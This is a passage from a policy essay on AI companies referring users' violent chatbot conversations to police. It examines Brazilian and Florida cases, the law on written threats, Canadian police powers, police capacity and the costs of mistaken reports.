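The Brazilian case, which OpenAI cites as a success, is much less clear. Police say that a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo spent almost two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and then killing himself. Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), which reprints a BBC report, says officers arrested him on 19 June, three days after the Ministry of Justice sent them the case. They believed he meant to kill the boy before the 20th. The indirect route through the FBI and the ministry left about a day to spare.

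Officers found a rope tied in a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances at the man's property. Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police station, told the BBC that the search had corroborated everything the platform supplied. That seems too strong. The noose suggests that the man was suicidal, but it is weak evidence of any plan involving his son. In September, investigators were still waiting for tests on the bottles and trying to find out whether he had approached a hitman, as he had apparently told ChatGPT.

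The farmer left custody after 54 days because the investigation was taking too long, but he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from the boy and the boy's mother. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. By mid-September prosecutors had not charged him, and under Brazilian law a crime normally exists only once someone has begun to carry it out.

This referral included an identifiable victim and a date, as reviewers would hope, but after three months the police still had not determined whether the plan was real. The order to stay away protects the child and restricts the man fairly little, since he had hardly any contact with the boy anyway. The 54 days are harder to justify if the investigation ends without a charge.

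Here too OpenAI sent only the user's messages, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of the BBC report. The criminal lawyer Maíra Fernandes told the BBC that investigators need the whole exchange to see whether the chatbot was responding to the man or steering him. The context matters because "I would do it on Friday" could be a sudden announcement or an answer in a story the chatbot was helping to write. OpenAI would not tell the BBC why it left out ChatGPT's replies. It may have wanted to disclose as little as possible, but leaving them out also keeps the police from seeing anything harmful ChatGPT wrote.

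Andrade said the case was only the third in Brazil to start with an alert from an AI company. Радио Азаттык's *В Бразилии задержали мужчину, обсуждавшего с ChatGPT убийство своего сына* reports that police have also arrested a 43-year-old man accused of discussing the murder of his 14-year-old son with ChatGPT for months. It is unclear who alerted the police.

### Can words typed to a chatbot be a criminal threat?

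Anthropic reported a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, to police after she told Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office "right the [bleep] now", according to Kresak (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*. The threat sounded imminent, and it is hard to blame a reviewer for calling the police. Wilkins reports that she is charged with making a written threat, a second-degree felony, which in Florida carries up to 15 years in prison. His account mentions no weapon or preparations, and does not give the time between her message and Anthropic's call.

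The charge depends on section 836.10 of the Florida Statutes, which makes it unlawful to "send, post, or transmit" a written threat to kill or injure someone "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person" (quoted in McArthur, 2022, *Felony or free speech*). Prosecutors can argue that this covers messages to Claude, because the woman's words went to Anthropic, where an employee could read them and did. The statute does not require that the writer want anyone to read the threat or that the target learn of it.

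Read literally, though, the law would also cover a threat in an unsent email or a private note kept online, because somebody at the company that stores it may be able to view it. Florida's legislature was probably thinking of public posts. In 2016 an appeals court threw out a case against a juvenile who had tweeted about shooting up a school, because he had not sent the tweets to the people he threatened. Lawmakers then widened the statute to reach public posts. The kind of case they wanted to cover arose in January 2026, when a beauty-school student was arrested after posting a photograph of herself with text saying she was about to shoot up the school (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, *Aveda Institute Student Arrested for Written Threats to Commit a Mass Shooting*, 2026). She said she was frustrated over a dress-code violation, but she had plainly addressed the post to other people.

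The First Amendment raises a further difficulty for prosecutors. It does not protect true threats, but the US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors must show the speaker was at least reckless, meaning the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. Someone who uses Claude like a diary, as the woman said she did, has little reason to consider how a reader would react. Prosecutors might answer that Anthropic's terms told her its staff could review chats. Each well-publicised referral also makes it harder for later users to argue that they didn't expect anyone to read theirs.

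In a similar California case, *People v. Felix* (2001), a man told a psychologist that he wanted to kill his former girlfriend, and the psychologist warned her. The court overturned his conviction for threatening her because there was too little evidence that he meant the threat to reach her. California's statute requires that intention and Florida's does not, so the case would not bind a Florida judge. It does show that the decision to warn is separate from the question of guilt, since the psychologist may have been right to warn her even though the patient had committed no crime by speaking.

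Zhou's guilty plea doesn't settle the question, because he had also threatened the woman directly. 凤凰网 reports that in some chats he told ChatGPT she did not know about the threats. A prosecution based only on those chats would have tested the question. When Florida police find only words, they can still ask a court to remove a dangerous person's guns, or take someone who appears mentally ill and dangerous for an examination lasting up to 72 hours. Neither requires a criminal charge.

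### Why the public cases are a poor sample

Almost everything known about referrals comes from cases that ended in an arrest, because sheriffs announce arrests and reporters can read the court files. If officers visit a novelist whose fiction was mistaken for a plan, and then leave, usually only the novelist and the police know about the visit, and the novelist may not know which company made the referral. Arrest cases therefore can't show how often referrals are mistaken.

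There are also few of them. The two news reports that OpenAI offered alongside its count of 200 referrals concern the farmer and, it seems, Zhou. OpenAI had reported both men by mid-June, so neither is among the 200 referrals, which it made from July onwards.

Better evidence that warnings can stop attacks comes from schools. In 2021 the US Secret Service published a study of 67 disrupted plots against American schools, many of them stopped after another student reported concerns. But those students knew the plotter, and could tell the police about a grievance or a gun in a bedroom. The study also left out warnings about students who were never going to attack, so it doesn't show how many such warnings there are for each real plot.

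Police forces that kept records of these reports could measure their effect by comparing people they visited soon after a report with similar people about whom reports arrived late or were lost. Mass killings are probably too rare for the comparison to show much about them, but it might show an effect on stalking or suicide.

### What the RCMP could have done in June 2025

The RCMP knew Van Rootselaar before the attack through the mental-health calls, hospital stays and gun seizure that Diab described. Officers can easily see a person known mainly for mental-health calls as a danger only to herself. A report from OpenAI in June 2025 might have led them to treat Van Rootselaar as a danger to others.

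Canadian police can act in such a case without waiting for a crime.

| Power | What police would need | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia's Mental Health Act, section 28 | Observation or information suggesting that someone with an apparent mental disorder is likely to endanger herself or others | Police take her to a doctor, who can have her held for 48 hours; a second doctor can extend that to a month, with renewals |
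| Criminal Code, section 117.04 | Reasonable grounds to believe that she has a weapon and that this is unsafe | Police search for and seize weapons, normally with a warrant; a judge can then ban her from having any for up to five years |
| Criminal Code, section 810.2 | Reasonable grounds to fear that she will seriously injure someone, and the attorney general's consent | A judge imposes conditions, including a weapons ban, usually for up to a year |

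OpenAI's messages could have helped with all three. The Mental Health Act expressly lets officers rely on information they receive, so they would not have had to see her behave dangerously. But she could have told them she was writing fiction, and unlike the detectives in Palm Beach County, they would probably have had no identified victim to check her story with.

Hospital detention is the least promising of these measures over eight months. Doctors could have kept her until February only by renewing her detention several times, and earlier stays had not resolved her problems. A court order that summer banning her from having weapons could have lasted until the day of the attack, but it would have worked only if someone enforced it.

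Removing the guns might have done more. Section 117.04 is aimed at weapons the dangerous person possesses, so if a relative owned them, the police might have had to ask a court to restrict the relative too, or persuade the relative to store them elsewhere. OpenAI's messages would have strengthened their argument. Whether this would have disarmed her in February depends on which guns she used and when she got them, because a search in June could not have found a gun she acquired in the autumn.

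Eight months would have given officers time to investigate properly and go back, which was impossible with Ikner's last messages at FSU, but the effect of a single visit could also have worn off in that time. Before Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother in Connecticut in 2025, people had reported him to police several times for disorderly conduct and public intoxication, according to PhilSTAR Life, most recently that March, when he was screaming in public. These reports weren't about a plan to kill, but they show how police can deal with a troubled man repeatedly without anyone connecting the incidents.

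A call to police in June would probably have led to a visit, which might have led to a search for guns. This supports British Columbia's claim that one call could have prevented the killings, but doesn't show that it would have.

### Whether police can handle the tips

Police can fail to act on a good warning. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz had guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. Staff closed the tip without sending it to agents in Florida. On 14 February Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland. The FBI admitted it had not followed its own procedures, and the Justice Department later agreed to pay victims and their families about $127 million. The caller knew Cruz personally, so the warning was better than most that a chatbot company could give, and it went to the same agency that OpenAI uses for its reports.

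The same route can also work quickly. In 2022 the FBI's tip centre told the sheriff in Lee County, Florida, that someone playing an online game had threatened a middle school. Detectives traced the account to a 14-year-old and arrested him at home, according to WINK News' *Teen arrested for threatening to conduct a shooting* (2022).

The best evidence about how the volume of reports affects police comes from the American tipline for child sexual abuse material, which received about 36 million reports in 2023. For a 2024 study, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University interviewed police, companies and tipline staff. They found that officers were overwhelmed and often couldn't tell which reports were urgent, partly because companies left out basic information. OpenAI, by comparison, made only 200 referrals in three months. Even the looser review in the earlier worked example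 would produce only roughly 10,000 reports a year, which would occupy about 90 officers full time if each report took two officers one day.

Total capacity may therefore matter less than opponents of reporting suggest, at least while reports number in the thousands. But the burden would fall unevenly. A threat of violence can't wait as some other reports can, and a vague one may go to a small rural detachment with few people to spare. Zhou's case also took far more than a day's work, because it involved federal agents, detectives, prosecutors and a court. A mandate that produced hundreds of thousands of reports could recreate the trouble at the child-abuse tipline, making the most dangerous person hard to find among them.

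### What a mistaken report costs

A wrongly reported user will usually lose less than the farmer did, but the loss can outlast the investigation. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, the company reported him, and the police investigated and cleared him. Google still refused to restore his account, which held years of emails and photographs, The New York Times reported in 2022. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it treated its own referral as proof against the user.

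The response to a referral depends heavily on which police force receives it. Carmine Marceno, the Lee County sheriff whose office arrested the woman Anthropic reported, had a 10-year-old boy arrested in 2022 over an alleged written threat. Within three hours, his office had posted images of the handcuffed child with the caption "This student's behavior is sickening", according to WINK News' *Alan Dershowitz gives case analysis of SWFL 10-year-old* (2022). McArthur counted at least two dozen children arrested in the county under the written-threats law between the start of 2020 and late 2022. A reviewer in San Francisco may expect police to check on a user, but in some places a referral can lead to an arrest and a press conference.

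Police visits can also be fatal. In June 2020 a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman from British Columbia, during a welfare check. The officer said she came at him with a knife. In 2025 police in Florida shot and killed Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. He had become attached to a persona that ChatGPT generated and had threatened OpenAI's staff, according to the OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025). His father, not OpenAI, had called the police. But a violence filter would probably flag a user like Taylor, and an armed response is unusually risky for people in his condition.

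Someone could also frame a former partner by typing threats into the partner's account and waiting for the company to call the police. There is no known case of this, but people have already tried to frame others with AI. WFTV reports that a Florida woman spent 24 hours in jail after she was arrested on evidence that investigators later thought may have been fabricated with an AI tool. Police would need to establish who typed the threats before arresting anyone.

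Some reports that mistake a user for an attacker could still prevent a suicide. Swanson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that Connecticut's law on removing guns from dangerous people prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 seizures. If many of the users whom companies mistake for attackers are suicidal, police visits that lead relatives to lock up the guns might save some of them. A company can make that outcome more likely by including ChatGPT's or Claude's replies and any signs of suicidal intent in the referral, so that the police know to send someone trained for a mental health crisis.
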